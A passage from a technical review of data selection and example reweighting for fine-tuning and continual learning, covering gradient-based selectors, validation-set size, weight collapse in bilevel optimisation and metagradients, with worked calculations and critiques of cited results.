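Reusing old gradients can also reduce computation. LESS, introduced by Mengzhou Xia and colleagues in 2024, ranks candidates by the similarity of their compressed gradients to those of a validation set, and recomputes all of these gradients at several points in training. *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (Su, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested how quickly the gradients go out of date by combining candidate gradients from 40 training steps earlier with fresh validation gradients. The resulting ranking had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the fully recomputed one, but its top tenth missed 10–22% of the examples in the recomputed top tenth.

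Errors near the cut-off matter most, so the program recomputes gradients only for the 30% of candidates that the old scores rank highest. This selected exactly the same top tenth as full recomputation in every setting tested, and made the gradient stage about 3.5 times faster. However, the gradients must come from a stable part of training, and agreement was worse early in training. Comparing the old and new scores of the recomputed candidates can reveal poor agreement without extra work.

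An accurate ranking can still produce a bad training set. In one experiment, the target was mathematics, and the pool was half school mathematics problems and half general instructions. The 1,000 top-ranked examples were all mathematics problems, but a model trained on them scored 13 points lower on the mathematics test than one trained on a random selection. Su and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the examples' sources and lengths. When they selected examples by the same kind of score but set quotas for source and length, the result was 12 points above random selection. Storing only MetaSP's top-scoring images had failed for a similar reason.

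Other methods select data during training. *Filter-then-Weight* (Wang, Baghershahi and colleagues, 2026) draws four times as many examples as it needs at each step. It picks the example whose gradient best matches the validation gradient, subtracts that gradient from the target, and then picks the best match to what is left. A near-copy of a chosen example therefore scores low. The method then finds the non-negative weights that bring the batch's combined gradient closest to the validation gradient, after adjusting for how the optimiser (the update rule used in training) rescales each parameter's step.

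A one-billion-parameter Llama model trained on a selected 5% of the data scored 48.67 on a multilingual question-answering test, compared with 47.16 with GREATS, the best competing online selector. The standard deviation of the first figure was 2.68, so the gap could be noise. Fitting the weights without the optimiser adjustment gave worse and much less stable results than using no weights, and allowing negative weights made training diverge.

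### Train on Validation

One-step scores can also be estimated from changes in loss, because the influence −α v · g is symmetric in the validation gradient v and the training gradient g. To first order, a step on a training example changes the validation loss by the same amount as a step on the validation set changes the loss on that example.

Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2025), in *Train on Validation (ToV)*, use this to score a whole pool at once. They calculate the loss on every candidate, train a copy of the model briefly on the validation set, and calculate the losses again. The change in each loss approximates that example's influence, and a fall means the example is helpful. In the earlier three-example calculation, a training step of size 0.1 on the old-task validation loss moves the parameters by (−0.1, 0.05). To first order, this changes the losses on a, b and c by −0.1, 0.05 and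 −0.15, which are the three old-task scores. SEAL's two-copy version also estimates influence from a difference in losses.

The program first trains the model on a small random part of the pool for four epochs. After each epoch, it trains a copy for one pass over the validation set at a tenth of the learning rate and records the change in every remaining candidate's loss. It averages these changes over the four epochs. Because short answers have noisier averages, it divides the candidates into ten groups by answer length and selects equally from each. The final selection is half top-scoring examples and half random ones.

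Jain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on up to 8,192 examples from a pool of 36,864, with 1,024 validation examples and 10,000 test examples from the target dataset. Selecting examples with the team's scores gave a lower test loss than random selection in all five experiments. It also beat LESS in four, but LESS was slightly better in the other, where the pool contained nothing from the target dataset. The learning rate had been tuned for random selection, which if anything put the new method at a disadvantage.

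One version of the score uses the size of the change and ignores its direction, so an example whose loss rises scores the same as one whose loss falls by the same amount. This version also beat random selection, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from finding examples relevant to the target, whether or not they are helpful according to the one-step estimate.

A developer with 1,024 target examples could also train on them directly, but the baselines (random selection, LESS and an uncertainty-based score) did not include this. The method could suit continual learning, because adding old-task examples to the validation set would let it estimate each new example's influence on the old tasks from losses alone. The experiments cover only the target task.

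### When no old data exist

All these methods need examples of the knowledge or skills they are meant to preserve. A developer who fine-tunes somebody else's model usually has none of its training data. Synthetic text can be used instead, but much of a large synthetic pool is repetitive or irrelevant to what the model is about to forget.

Zhang, Wu and Du (2026), in *NADS*, find the relevant part by letting a copy of the model forget. They fine-tune this copy, which they call the navigator, on the new task with no protection, and compare its predictions on the synthetic examples with the original model's. The score of an example is the average over its tokens of

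KL(P_original ‖ P_navigator) × exp(−γ H(P_original)).

The KL divergence measures how far the navigator's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's. H is the entropy of the original model's prediction. It is high when that model spreads its probability over many tokens, so the second factor reduces the score where there was no firm prediction to preserve. Zhang and colleagues set γ to 0.7.

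Suppose only two words are possible at some position, and the original model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the navigator gives both 0.5. The divergence is 0.37 and the confidence factor is 0.80, so the token contributes 0.29. If the original model had given both words 0.5 and the navigator had given them 0.15 and 0.85, the divergence would be about the same, at 0.34, but the token would contribute only 0.21.

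The program then picks 5% of the pool, balancing high scores against variety in the model's internal representations of the examples. Training restarts from the original model on the new task. A penalty, like the one in the replay method DER, discourages the final model from departing from the original's predictions on the selected examples.

In the main experiment, the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 learned to write code. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its score on a coding test from 28.16% to 45.13%, but lowered its average on four tests of general ability from 42.96% to 37.47%. With NADS, the model scored 44.39% on coding and averaged 42.52% on the general tests, so it kept nearly all of the coding gain and nearly all of its general ability. The best competing method for choosing synthetic examples gave 42.58% on coding and 41.43% on the general tests. The gains on two larger models were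 similar.

Most of the benefit depended on which examples the program chose. When the same number of examples were chosen at random, with the same penalty, the general average was 37.96%, hardly better than with no protection. Without the variety term, the average was 40.21%.

The navigator also has to train long enough for its forgetting to reveal what is at risk, but not so long that its changes no longer resemble those of normal fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues stop training it when its loss on 1,000 held-out new-task examples is lowest. Their experiments cover a single fine-tuning stage. In a longer sequence, every stage would need its own navigator, and a skill absent from the synthetic pool would be unprotected at every stage.

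### Continual pre-training

Continual pre-training extends a model's original training with billions of words from a new field, such as medicine. Mixing in general text to prevent forgetting uses up much of the training budget. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, instead choose medical documents according to which parameters each would change.

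They estimate each parameter's Fisher information, which is the average of its squared gradient over a sample of general text. A high value means that the model's predictions on such text are sensitive to that parameter. The method makes two copies of each candidate's gradient. The "anchor" copy multiplies every entry by the square root of its Fisher value, which emphasises parameters important for old skills. The "frontier" copy divides by the same number and emphasises parameters that the old skills hardly use. The program then looks for documents whose gradients are large and varied in both copies. For a single document, the objective is

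log(1 + β ‖anchor‖²) + a log(1 + c ‖frontier‖²),

where β, a and c are constants. For several documents, it uses determinants, which grow more slowly when the gradients point in similar directions.

Zhao and colleagues say that the anchor term protects existing abilities, but the formula gives a document more credit for having a large gradient in sensitive parameters. Its value stays the same if every gradient is reversed. A document that would lower the loss on general text can therefore get the same credit as one that would raise it by the same amount, whereas an old-task influence score would give them opposite signs. The term does seem to work, since removing it in a test on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, increased the average drop in accuracy on general tests from 0.4 to 5.0 points. This may be because medical documents that have large gradients in sensitive parameters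 tend to be well written and also exercise general skills.

Training TinyLlama on one billion selected tokens raised its accuracy on medical questions by 3.0 points and lowered its general accuracy by 0.6. Training it instead on ten billion tokens, with replay that mixed general text into the medical data, lowered its medical accuracy by 2.0 points and its general accuracy by 0.8.

Zhao and colleagues call this a tenfold gain in token efficiency. But the replay model did worse on medical questions than the starting model at every token budget they tested, so the comparison cannot show how many tokens a successful replay run would need. At four billion tokens, random selection without replay gained 0.2 points on medical questions and lost 3.5 on general tests, while the new method gained 5.5 and lost 0.4. The method also needs a substitute for the old data. Zhao and colleagues estimated the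 Fisher values from 50,000 general documents, mostly web text, which may not represent everything the model originally learned.

### Selectors that favour the current stage

Protecting old skills does not ensure that a model will learn the next task easily. *The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Yang, Zeng and Yang, 2026) argues that data selectors should be judged over a sequence of stages, and calls a selector myopic if it improves the current stage but makes later ones worse. The paper's main sequence is general instructions, mathematics, code, reasoning and then safety, and each selector picks a quarter of the data at every stage.

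The table gives some of their reported figures. Forgetting is the average drop from the best earlier score on previous stages. Future learning measures how quickly the model improves at the start of the next stage, and higher is better.

| Selector | Current-stage score | Forgetting | Future learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.2 | 4.8 | 0.61 |
| Largest or best-aligned gradients | 62.4 | 9.4 | 0.52 |
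| Diversity only | 59.5 | 4.3 | 0.63 |
| Usefulness and diversity | 62.0 | 5.5 | 0.62 |
| Long-Horizon Aware Selection | 61.4 | 3.9 | 0.67 |

The gradient selector has the best current score and the worst forgetting, about twice that of random selection. However, Yang and colleagues do not establish that these figures come from real training runs. They report an adapter size, an optimiser and averages over three seeds, but no learning rate or training length. They identify the model only as an "8B-class open LLM" and list "candidate datasets" without saying which ones they used. They also write of "LoRA-style adaptation dynamics" and of what "the intended implementation" evaluates, which would suit a simulation, though they never say they ran one. The numbers can illustrate the argument, but they are not good evidence of how large the effect is in practice.

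The argument itself is a short calculation. Let ḡ be the average gradient of the selected batch, u the gradient of the next stage's loss, and H that loss's Hessian. If the next-stage loss is quadratic, one step on the batch changes it by

−α ḡ · u + (α²/2) ḡᵀ H ḡ.

To first order, the improvement on the current task depends on the dot product of ḡ with the current task's gradient. This dot product does not determine ḡ · u, so two batches can help the current task equally but affect the next one differently. Yang and colleagues conclude that the batch with the smaller ḡ · u leads to a higher loss in the next stage.

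That conclusion leaves out the squared-step term, which their proof drops by assuming that the step is small enough or that the term is about the same for both batches. Suppose the next stage's loss is five times the squared distance from its best parameters, and the model is 0.1 away along the first axis, so the loss is 0.05 and u = (1, 0). The current task's gradient is (0, 1) and the learning rate is 0.1. Batches with gradients (−1, 1), (1, 1) and (4, 1) all improve the current task equally to first order. After one step, the next-stage loss is 0.25, 0.05 and 0.50. The third batch has the largest ḡ · u but leaves the highest loss, because its step overshoots the next stage's best parameters along the first axis.

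Leaving the term out is reasonable for a single step at normal fine-tuning learning rates, and Nikdan and colleagues found the corresponding term in their own objective negligible. But a fine-tuning stage consists of many steps, which together change the model much more than one step would.

The calculation shows that a selector can harm later stages, but not that gradient selectors usually do. Yang and colleagues attribute the harm to these selectors choosing examples whose gradients point in similar directions. If the next task could lie in any direction, such a batch is on average no worse aligned with it than a varied batch with the same overall gradient length. However, its benefit varies more between tasks, so it helps some future tasks and does little for many others. Yang and colleagues accept that a gradient selector can help the next stage if its task is similar, and that favouring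 the current stage is sensible if the model will not be updated again.

Evidence from other experiments is limited. Su and colleagues' all-mathematics selection shows that a narrow choice can do harm, but the harm was to performance on the current task. Zhang and colleagues used LESS to choose 10% of the coding data, and the model kept more general ability than after ordinary fine-tuning on all of it, averaging 40.73% against 37.47%. The shorter training may explain this, and they did not compare the selection with a random 10%.

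As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose Long-Horizon Aware Selection, which adds three terms to a score for current usefulness and diversity. The first rewards examples that cover skills missing from earlier selections, the second rewards agreement with a small validation set that stands in for future tasks, and the third penalises repeated choices from the same skill or gradient direction. The method goes beyond ordinary diversity because a pool of mathematics problems can vary in topic and difficulty and still teach nothing about code. No experiment removes the terms one at a time, so it is unclear which ones matter.

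There is independent evidence for diversity from Su and colleagues' quotas and from the loss of general ability when Zhang and colleagues removed their variety term. Neither group measured how easily the model learned a later task. The stand-in for future tasks has no comparable support and is harder to build, because the developer has to guess what those tasks will be. Yang and colleagues suggest a standing collection of tests covering instructions, mathematics, code, factual accuracy and harmlessness, and warn against tuning it to a single benchmark. The collection is no longer an independent test if the developer also uses it to report the model's final performance.

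## What goes wrong when weights and model are learned together

Weighting can fail even with a large, clean and representative validation set. Methods such as SEAL keep a score for every example and adjust the scores while the model is training. Ivanova and Ablin (2023) analysed this process of learning weights and model together in *A Challenge in Reweighting Data with Bilevel Optimization*, and found that the weights tend to concentrate on a few examples, so the model ends up learning from those alone.

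They studied the same kind of bilevel problem, with non-negative weights that sum to one and a validation set drawn from the data the model will be used on.

### The ideal weights

If both datasets were large enough to treat as continuous distributions, an ideal weight for an example would be its density in the target data divided by its density in the training data. The weighted training loss would then equal the target loss, so minimising one would minimise the other. This requires the training data to cover everything in the target data and both losses to have the same form.

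In replay, an example's ideal weight depends mostly on how much data its task supplies. Suppose a learner on the fifth task of Split CIFAR-10 has 300 stored images from earlier tasks and 10,000 new ones, and all five tasks matter equally. The stored images should get 80% of the total weight and the new ones 20%, so each stored image should weigh about 133 times as much as a new one. Images that are about equally common within a task should have similar weights, so the ideal weighting spreads each task's weight over many images.

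The density ratio is hard to estimate from finite data because an image in the validation set almost never also appears in the training set. Bilevel optimisation learns the weights without estimating any densities.

### The exact method and the warm start

The exact method repeats three steps:

1. It trains the model until it reaches the minimum of the weighted training loss.
2. It computes each example's influence on the validation loss with the full formula, −vᵀ H⁻¹ g, where H is now the Hessian of the weighted training loss.
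3. It multiplies each weight by exp(−η × influence), where η is the learning rate for the weights, and rescales the weights to sum to one.

Step 1 takes too much computation for a large model, so the warm-started method replaces it with a single gradient step from the model's current parameters. The influence scores then describe a half-trained model, but the method still uses them to set the example weights.

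### Why fast weights collapse

Suppose the weights change so fast that the model is practically frozen. If all examples have the same Hessian, their scores stay fixed, and each update multiplies every example's weight by its own constant factor before rescaling. Examples a, b and c from earlier had old-task scores of −0.1, 0.05 and −0.15. With equal starting weights and η = 1, ten updates bring their weights to 0.35, 0.08 and 0.57. After 100 updates, c has 99.3% of the weight, although a was two-thirds as helpful by score.

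Refitting the model prevents this. At the minimum of the weighted loss, the weighted gradients sum to zero, so the weighted average of the influence scores is zero too. If c had all the weight, the refitted model would fit c as well as it could, and c's gradient and score would be zero. Any other example that could still lower the validation loss would then gain weight, and c would lose it.

When the examples have different Hessians, the scores change somewhat as the weights change, even if the model is frozen. The weights can settle only when every example that still has weight has the same score. Each score is the dot product of that example's gradient with one shared vector, −H⁻¹v. This vector has one entry for each of the model's p parameters, so in general it can make at most p scores equal. So if the weights settle, at most p examples keep any weight.

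Ivanova and Ablin illustrated this with five examples and three parameters. At most three weights stayed above zero, and from most random starting points only one did. They could not prove that the weights always converge, and some of their simulations oscillated.

They also proved that if the weights move much more slowly than the model, the warm-started method follows the same path as the exact one, and that if the weights move much faster, the model trains as though the collapsed weights had been there from the start. Practical runs lie between these extremes, and in the experiments they tended towards collapse.

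### Two clusters of points

The clearest demonstration is a small regression problem. The training points form two clusters, each with its own linear relationship between the two inputs and the target. The validation points all come from the first cluster. A linear model cannot fit both clusters, so the ideal weights are equal across the first cluster and zero on the second.

With equal weights, the model settled on a compromise that matched neither cluster. The exact method, practical here because a formula gives the best linear model directly, found nearly equal weights on the first cluster and almost none on the second. The warm-started method put all its weight on a few points. Random noise in the targets averages out over a whole cluster but not over a few points, so the model's estimate of the first relationship was worse. A higher learning rate for the weights made this collapse onto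 a few points more severe.

In another test, with 500 training points and 100 validation points, Ivanova and Ablin replaced the multiplicative update with gradient descent on unconstrained numbers, which they converted into weights that sum to one. The weights still collapsed, so the multiplicative update was not the only cause. Between about 1,000 and 5,000 iterations, the weights correctly picked out the first cluster without collapsing, and a model fitted to them would have been good. But the model trained alongside them converged only after the weights had collapsed.

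### Cleaning mislabelled digits

Their largest experiment trained a linear model on 8,000 images of handwritten digits, 90% of them with wrong labels, and used a validation set with correct labels. The program kept a running estimate of H⁻¹v instead of solving for it at each step. The researchers ran 12,000 iterations for each of many ratios between the example weights' learning rate and the model's.

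When the ratio was very low, the weights barely moved and accuracy on separate images was about 10%, no better than guessing. With ratios between 0.1 and 100, the weights identified the correctly labelled images, and the model did almost as well as one trained only on the 800 clean ones. Above that range, the weights collapsed, eventually onto a single image, and accuracy fell. Accuracy was still much higher than a model trained only on that image would reach, because the model had learned from many images before the collapse.

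Within the usable range, convergence took about 1,000 times as long at a ratio of 0.1 as at 100, so a user who wants a fast run has to use a ratio close to the point of collapse. That point also depends on the scale of the losses and the number of examples, so a ratio of 100 is not a reliable choice for another problem.

Ivanova and Ablin tracked collapse using the entropy of the weights, which is high when the weights are spread out. They give the entropy of ideal weights as (1 − 0.9) log 8,000, or about 0.9, which is too low. Equal weights on 800 images have an entropy of log 800, or about 6.7, and an entropy of 0.9 would correspond to equal weights on only two or three. The accuracy results do not depend on this figure.

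### What carries over to deep networks

The analysis assumes strong convexity, meaning the loss on every example curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Each set of weights then has exactly one best model, and the Hessian is always invertible. The analysis also assumes that the weights sum to one, so one example's weight can rise only if others fall. The proofs treat training as a continuous process without sampling noise.

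Neural networks violate the first assumption. Grangier, Ablin and Hannun (2023) point out in *Adaptive Training Distributions with Scalable Online Bilevel Optimization* that a network's training loss has many minimisers, so "the best model for these weights" is not well defined. The limit of p examples does not restrict ResNet-18 on Split CIFAR-10, because the network has far more parameters than each task has images. Small differences still grow exponentially, whatever the number of parameters, as long as the scores change slowly compared with the weights.

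Deep networks also retain traces of earlier data weights. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues, 2022) shows that a warm start and full retraining are equivalent if the inner problem is strongly convex and is solved completely at each round. Otherwise they can differ greatly. In one test, the outer variables were the pixels and label of a single synthetic image, and the aim was for a classifier trained on that image alone to recognise handwritten digits. The classifier trained alongside the changing image had in effect trained on every version of it, and reached 90.8% accuracy. A new classifier trained only on the final image reached 12.9%.

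Their test did not involve example weights, but the same memory would affect them too. A late collapse of the weights might harm the finished model less than the theory suggests, as happened with the digits. However, the final weights would poorly reflect which examples the model learned from, and retraining on them could go badly wrong. SEAL avoids part of this problem because it uses its scores only to rank examples. In the frozen-model calculation, a, b and c rank the same after 100 updates as after one.

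### Weights that last one step

MetaSP and the method of Ren and colleagues discard their weights after every update, so a small advantage cannot compound over thousands of steps. But their scores estimate an example's effect only one step ahead.

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) first described the problem with looking only a short way ahead in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*. They called it short-horizon bias. Their paper is about choosing learning rates, but Mengye Ren also worked on the reweighting method.

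When the loss is shaped like a long valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor, sampling noise keeps pushing the parameters up the sides. Cutting the learning rate damps this movement and lowers the loss at once, so a rule that minimises the loss after one step cuts it early. The model then makes almost no progress along the floor, where most of the long-term gain lies.

On a version with 1,000 parameters, they compared three ways of setting the learning rate and momentum (the share of each step carried into the next) over 250 steps. Choosing the values that were best for the next step gave a final loss of 63.86, the best fixed values gave 42.19, and a schedule optimised for the final loss gave 4.25. This bias towards short-term gains occurs only with both noise and uneven curvature. Without noise, choosing step by step matched the optimised schedule.

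The bias also appeared when Wu and colleagues fitted learning-rate schedules for a small neural network that classified digits, using horizons from 100 to 20,000 steps. After 20,000 steps, the training loss with the 100-step schedule was more than a thousand times that with the 20,000-step schedule, although the gap in classification error was much smaller. Adapting the learning rate during training with a five-step horizon also lowered it too quickly, both on digits and on CIFAR-10.

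Example weights could suffer from the same bias. Suppose the validation loss is 5x² + 0.05y² and the model is at x = 0.1, y = 5. The steep x direction accounts for only 0.05 of the total loss of 1.30, but the gradient is (1, 0.5), so an example whose gradient is (1, 0) gets twice the one-step credit of an example whose gradient is (0, 1). Without noise, x would soon reach its minimum and the first example would lose its advantage. If noise keeps pushing x away from the minimum, the first example can repeatedly regain that advantage while y improves slowly. Wu and colleagues did not test this, and whether MetaSP loses accuracy in this way is an open question.

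Some evidence suggests that the horizon does not have a large effect. *DataRater* (Calian, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) trained a network to weight text for pre-training and tried horizons of one, two, four and eight model updates. Two updates worked about as well as four or eight. The horizon may matter less for data weights than for learning rates, or eight updates may still be too few to show the difference.

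### Metagradients through whole training runs

The alternative is to differentiate through training to get a metagradient, the gradient of the finished model's validation loss with respect to a choice made before or during training. MAGIC, the influence method described earlier, depends on this calculation. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) made computing metagradients practical for models with billions of parameters.

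The calculation works backwards through the training run and requires the model's state at every step. Saving every state would take too much storage, so the REPLAY algorithm saves a few and recreates the rest by rerunning parts of the training with the same random choices. For T steps and a branching number k, it stores about k log_k T states and runs training about 1 + log_k T times. With 3,125 steps and k = 5, that is about 25 stored states and six runs. Differentiating a training step also takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass.

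Metagradients of standard training were often infinite or useless, because tiny changes in the data could affect the final model erratically. Engstrom and colleagues therefore changed the training set-up, for example by widening the network and scaling down its final output, until the model responded more smoothly to such changes. This reduced accuracy slightly.

Their learning-rate experiment is directly relevant to short-horizon bias. They started from a poor, constant learning rate for a CIFAR-10 classifier and took 50 metagradient steps, each based on a complete training run. The resulting schedule matched the best one from a grid search over hundreds of settings. So the short horizon causes the tendency to cut the rate too early, and gradient-based tuning can avoid it.

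Data selection uses a shorter horizon. In each round the program trains a new model and computes how a tiny extra weight on each candidate example at one late step would change the final loss. It then raises or lowers by one the number of times some candidates appear in the training set. The late step was 2,800 of 3,125 for a model of images and captions, and 150 steps before the end for a language model. The method therefore measures an example's effect over the last few hundred steps and uses it to estimate the effect of adding a copy throughout training.

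The procedure resembles the exact bilevel method in that it refits the model after every change and lets an example gain at most one copy per round. The number of copies per example could still become uneven, and in later rounds parts of the selected dataset could contain many duplicates.

On DataComp-small, a public competition to choose training data from 12.8 million image–caption pairs, the selected data improved on the previous best entry by about as much as that entry had improved on random data. For the language model Gemma-2B, the pool was about 270,000 instruction examples:

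| Training data | Reasoning test (BBH) | Knowledge test (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 35.2% | 41.2% |
| Chosen by LESS | 35.2% | 41.8% |
| Chosen by metagradients | 36.7% | 42.5% |

The reasoning test has 920 questions, so sampling error alone could explain a 1.5-point difference. The knowledge test has more than 18,000 questions, which makes its smaller gain more convincing. Engstrom and colleagues also saw signs of overfitting to the few examples that guided the selection.

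Each round needs a full training run and can't start until the previous one finishes. In continual learning, a developer could use the method between stages, when there is time to train the next stage several times.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy for collapse is to update the weights more slowly. For example, *Improving Generalization via Meta-Learning on Hard Samples* (Jain, Suggala and Shenoy, 2024) updates the weights of an image classifier's training examples only once every several classifier steps. This brings the method closer to the exact one but, as the digit experiment showed, makes training take longer.

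Another approach penalises weights for moving far from a preset level. *A Bayesian Approach to Data Point Selection* (2024) controls how far they can drift with a constant, and reports that weights sometimes fell to zero when the constant was too high. On CIFAR-10 with half the data noisy, a constant of 0.5 gave the noisy examples higher weights than the clean ones, and 0.05 gave both about the same weight. Only values of 0.00005 or less clearly favoured the clean examples. The squared penalty in Influence Distillation has a similar purpose.

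Capping each example's weight guarantees that the total is spread over a minimum number of examples. If the weights sum to one and none can exceed 1/800, at least 800 examples must have nonzero weight. The cap is hard to choose because, in the digit experiment, it would require knowing how many labels were correct. SEAL applies a cap of this kind by keeping a fixed share of the top-ranked examples and weighting them equally.

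Calian and colleagues combine several safeguards. A network with 50 million parameters scores each text, so similar texts tend to get similar scores, which makes it harder for a single text to take most of the weight. Each text is weighted only relative to the others in its batch. Eight language models train in parallel using the scorer's weights, and they periodically restart from scratch, which limits how much earlier weights affect them. The finished scorer then filters data for new models, and every text that passes counts equally.

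Filtering in this way let a one-billion-parameter model match one trained on unfiltered data with up to 46.6% less computation. The gains were large on loosely filtered web text but minor on a dataset that was already clean. Training the scorer took about 58% of the computation needed to train one such model, so it is worthwhile only if several models use it. The experiments used fixed datasets and did not test whether a scorer would stay useful as a model moves from one task to the next.

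## Small, noisy and unrepresentative validation sets

Slower weight updates prevent collapse, but they still train the model to lower the validation loss. If the validation set is unreliable, better optimisation only fits the model more closely to it. The set can be unreliable in four ways. It may be so small that the sign of an influence score depends on chance. The example weights may overfit to it. The model may already have trained on it, so its loss no longer reveals forgetting. It may also differ from the data the model later receives.

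### How many examples a score needs

A one-step score depends on v · g, where v is the average gradient over the validation examples, so v · g is the average of the validation examples' individual products with g. Suppose the true average is −0.5, meaning the training example harms the old tasks, and the individual products have a standard deviation of 3. The average of n products has a standard deviation of 3/√n, which is 0.55 for 30 validation examples and 0.17 for 300. The estimate has the wrong sign about 18% of the time with 30 examples and about 0.2% of the time with 300.

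MetaSP samples 30 old-task images when the buffer holds 300. The table shows how often the sign would be wrong if the true product were smaller but the spread stayed the same.

| True product | 30 examples | 100 examples | 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 18% | 5% | 0.2% |
| −0.25 | 32% | 20% | 7% |
| −0.1 | 43% | 37% | 28% |

Halving the true product quadruples the number of examples needed for the same error rate. How much the errors matter depends on how the program uses the scores. MetaSP changes each weight in proportion to its score, so a wrong sign on a tiny score does little damage. Ren and colleagues' rule gives zero weight to every example with a positive score, so a wrong sign matters even when the score is small.

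The errors are also shared across the batch, because every example is scored against the same sampled gradient. In the earlier calculation, the true old-task gradient was (1, −0.5), and the old-task scores of a, b and c were −0.1, 0.05 and −0.15. If a small sample gave (0.7, 0.1) instead, the scores would be −0.07, −0.01 and −0.06. Example b would wrongly look helpful, and so would every other example with a similar gradient.

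MetaSP redraws the sample at every step, so some of these errors cancel. The error cannot fall below the level in the last column, because the buffer is itself a single sample of 300 images.

Wrong labels in the validation set weaken the signal further. If half the labels are random and their products average zero, the average product shrinks from −0.5 to −0.25. With 300 examples and the same spread, the error rate rises from 0.2% to 7%. Labels that are wrong in a consistent direction do more harm, because adding examples does not average out the error.

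### Two experiments on validation size

In some experiments, very small validation sets have been enough. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, studied reward models, which learn from pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. They flipped 6.56% of the labels in a set of 15,000 pairs to favour the longer answer. In a second test, they flipped 4.17% to favour the more sycophantic answer. They then trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B and scored every training pair using the influence function with an approximate Hessian.

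The validation set for the length test contained 2,629 pairs in which the preferred answer was helpful and short. The one for sycophancy contained 171 pairs in which the preferred answer was helpful and objective. Min and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen flipped pair gets a more harmful score than a randomly chosen unflipped one, so guessing gives 0.5. Influence scores reached 0.800 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, while the best simple alternative, based on the model's confidence, reached 0.616 and 0.585. When the researchers tried smaller validation sets, they found that AUC stopped improving beyond about 50 examples for length and 100 for sycophancy.

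This is consistent with the 18% error rate above, because AUC measures how well the scores rank all 15,000 pairs, and a ranking can be useful even when many individual scores are wrong. The flipped pairs also shared one simple fault, so their gradients were probably similar. Even with an AUC of 0.8, a threshold that caught 80% of the pairs flipped for length also flagged 34% of the others, so only about one in seven flagged pairs had been flipped.

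Averaging also helped in the same paper's simulation of an expert and a novice, who scored answers on the same four criteria but weighted them differently. Min and colleagues corrected the novice's four weights using influence scores computed against the expert's labels, and 50 expert-labelled pairs were enough to do this reasonably well. The novice had labelled 8,218 pairs, so errors in individual influence scores had little effect on the four weights.

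In the second experiment, shrinking the validation set reduced performance modestly. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima*, looked for mislabelled images in CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 labelled by human annotators, using the set of labels with the most errors. When they cut the clean validation set from 10,000 images to 1,000, the AUC fell from 0.965 to 0.937 for their own method and from 0.658 to 0.648 for a standard influence function. The standard method lost little because sampling noise was not its main weakness. Even the smallest of these validation sets was more than 30 times the size of MetaSP's old-task sample, so the experiment is weak evidence about buffers of a few hundred images.

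### Fitting the validation set

A program that adjusts weights to lower a validation loss will also exploit chance features of the validation examples. The size of this effect follows from the same numbers. Take a training example whose gradient has length 1 and whose true product with the validation gradient is p. The program estimates the product as p̂ and changes the example's weight in proportion to p̂. To first order, this lowers the loss on the validation sample by α p̂² and the loss on new data by α p̂ p. On average, these two quantities are

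α (p² + 9/n) and α p²,

because 9/n is the variance of the estimate. With p = −0.5 and 30 validation examples, the apparent gain is 0.55α and the real one is 0.25α, so more than half of the improvement is an illusion. With 300 examples the apparent gain is 0.28α.

Each free weight adds to the illusory part of the validation improvement, as long as the gradients point in unrelated directions. A method that learns a separate weight for each of 10,000 replayed images can fit thousands of coincidences in the validation set, while one that learns a single multiplier for all of them can fit only one. If the next step uses the same validation examples, the same coincidences recur and the illusory gains add up.

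Selecting the top-scoring examples makes this worse. If 10,000 training examples had no true effect, and their estimates had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.55, the highest estimated product would still be about 2.1, four times the real effect in the calculation above.

*Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2020) is an early demonstration of overfitting to a small validation set. Jonathan Lorraine, Paul Vicol and David Duvenaud gave every parameter of an image classifier its own weight-decay setting, which controls how strongly training pulls that parameter towards zero, and tuned all the settings to lower the validation loss. Large standard networks reached 100% accuracy on a small CIFAR-10 validation set without training directly on its images. Weighting each training example separately gives the optimiser a similar amount of freedom.

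Fan Bao and colleagues put a limit on the problem in *Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021). For smooth losses and outer step sizes that shrink over time, they showed that

expected loss on new data − expected loss on the validation set ≤ C T^κ / m,

where T is the number of updates to the outer variables and m is the number of validation examples. The constant C and the exponent κ, which is between 0 and 1, depend on the step sizes and the smoothness of the loss. Doubling the validation set halves the bound. More updates loosen it, though less than proportionally. If κ were 0.5, for example, 100 times as many updates would make it ten times as loose. The number of weights does not appear directly, though it can affect the constants.

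The bound assumes that the validation examples are an independent sample of the data the model will encounter, which is untrue when the model also trains on them. Bao and colleagues also proved that penalties on both the outer variables and the model reduce this kind of overfitting. These penalties work similarly to those that keep weights from collapsing.

An experiment by Min and colleagues shows how misleading a reused validation set can be. They flipped back the labels of the training pairs with the most harmful scores and retrained the reward model. They then measured its accuracy on the short-answer validation set that had produced the scores, and on a matching set of pairs in which the better answer was the longer one.

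| Training data | Accuracy, shorter answer better | Accuracy, longer answer better |
|---|---|---|
| With planted length bias | 49.93% | 44.93% |
| 3.28% of labels flipped by influence | 54.54% | 42.84% |
| 6.56% flipped | 59.37% | 40.78% |
| 9.84% flipped | 64.12% | 38.07% |
| Original labels, no planted bias | 58.53% | 41.82% |

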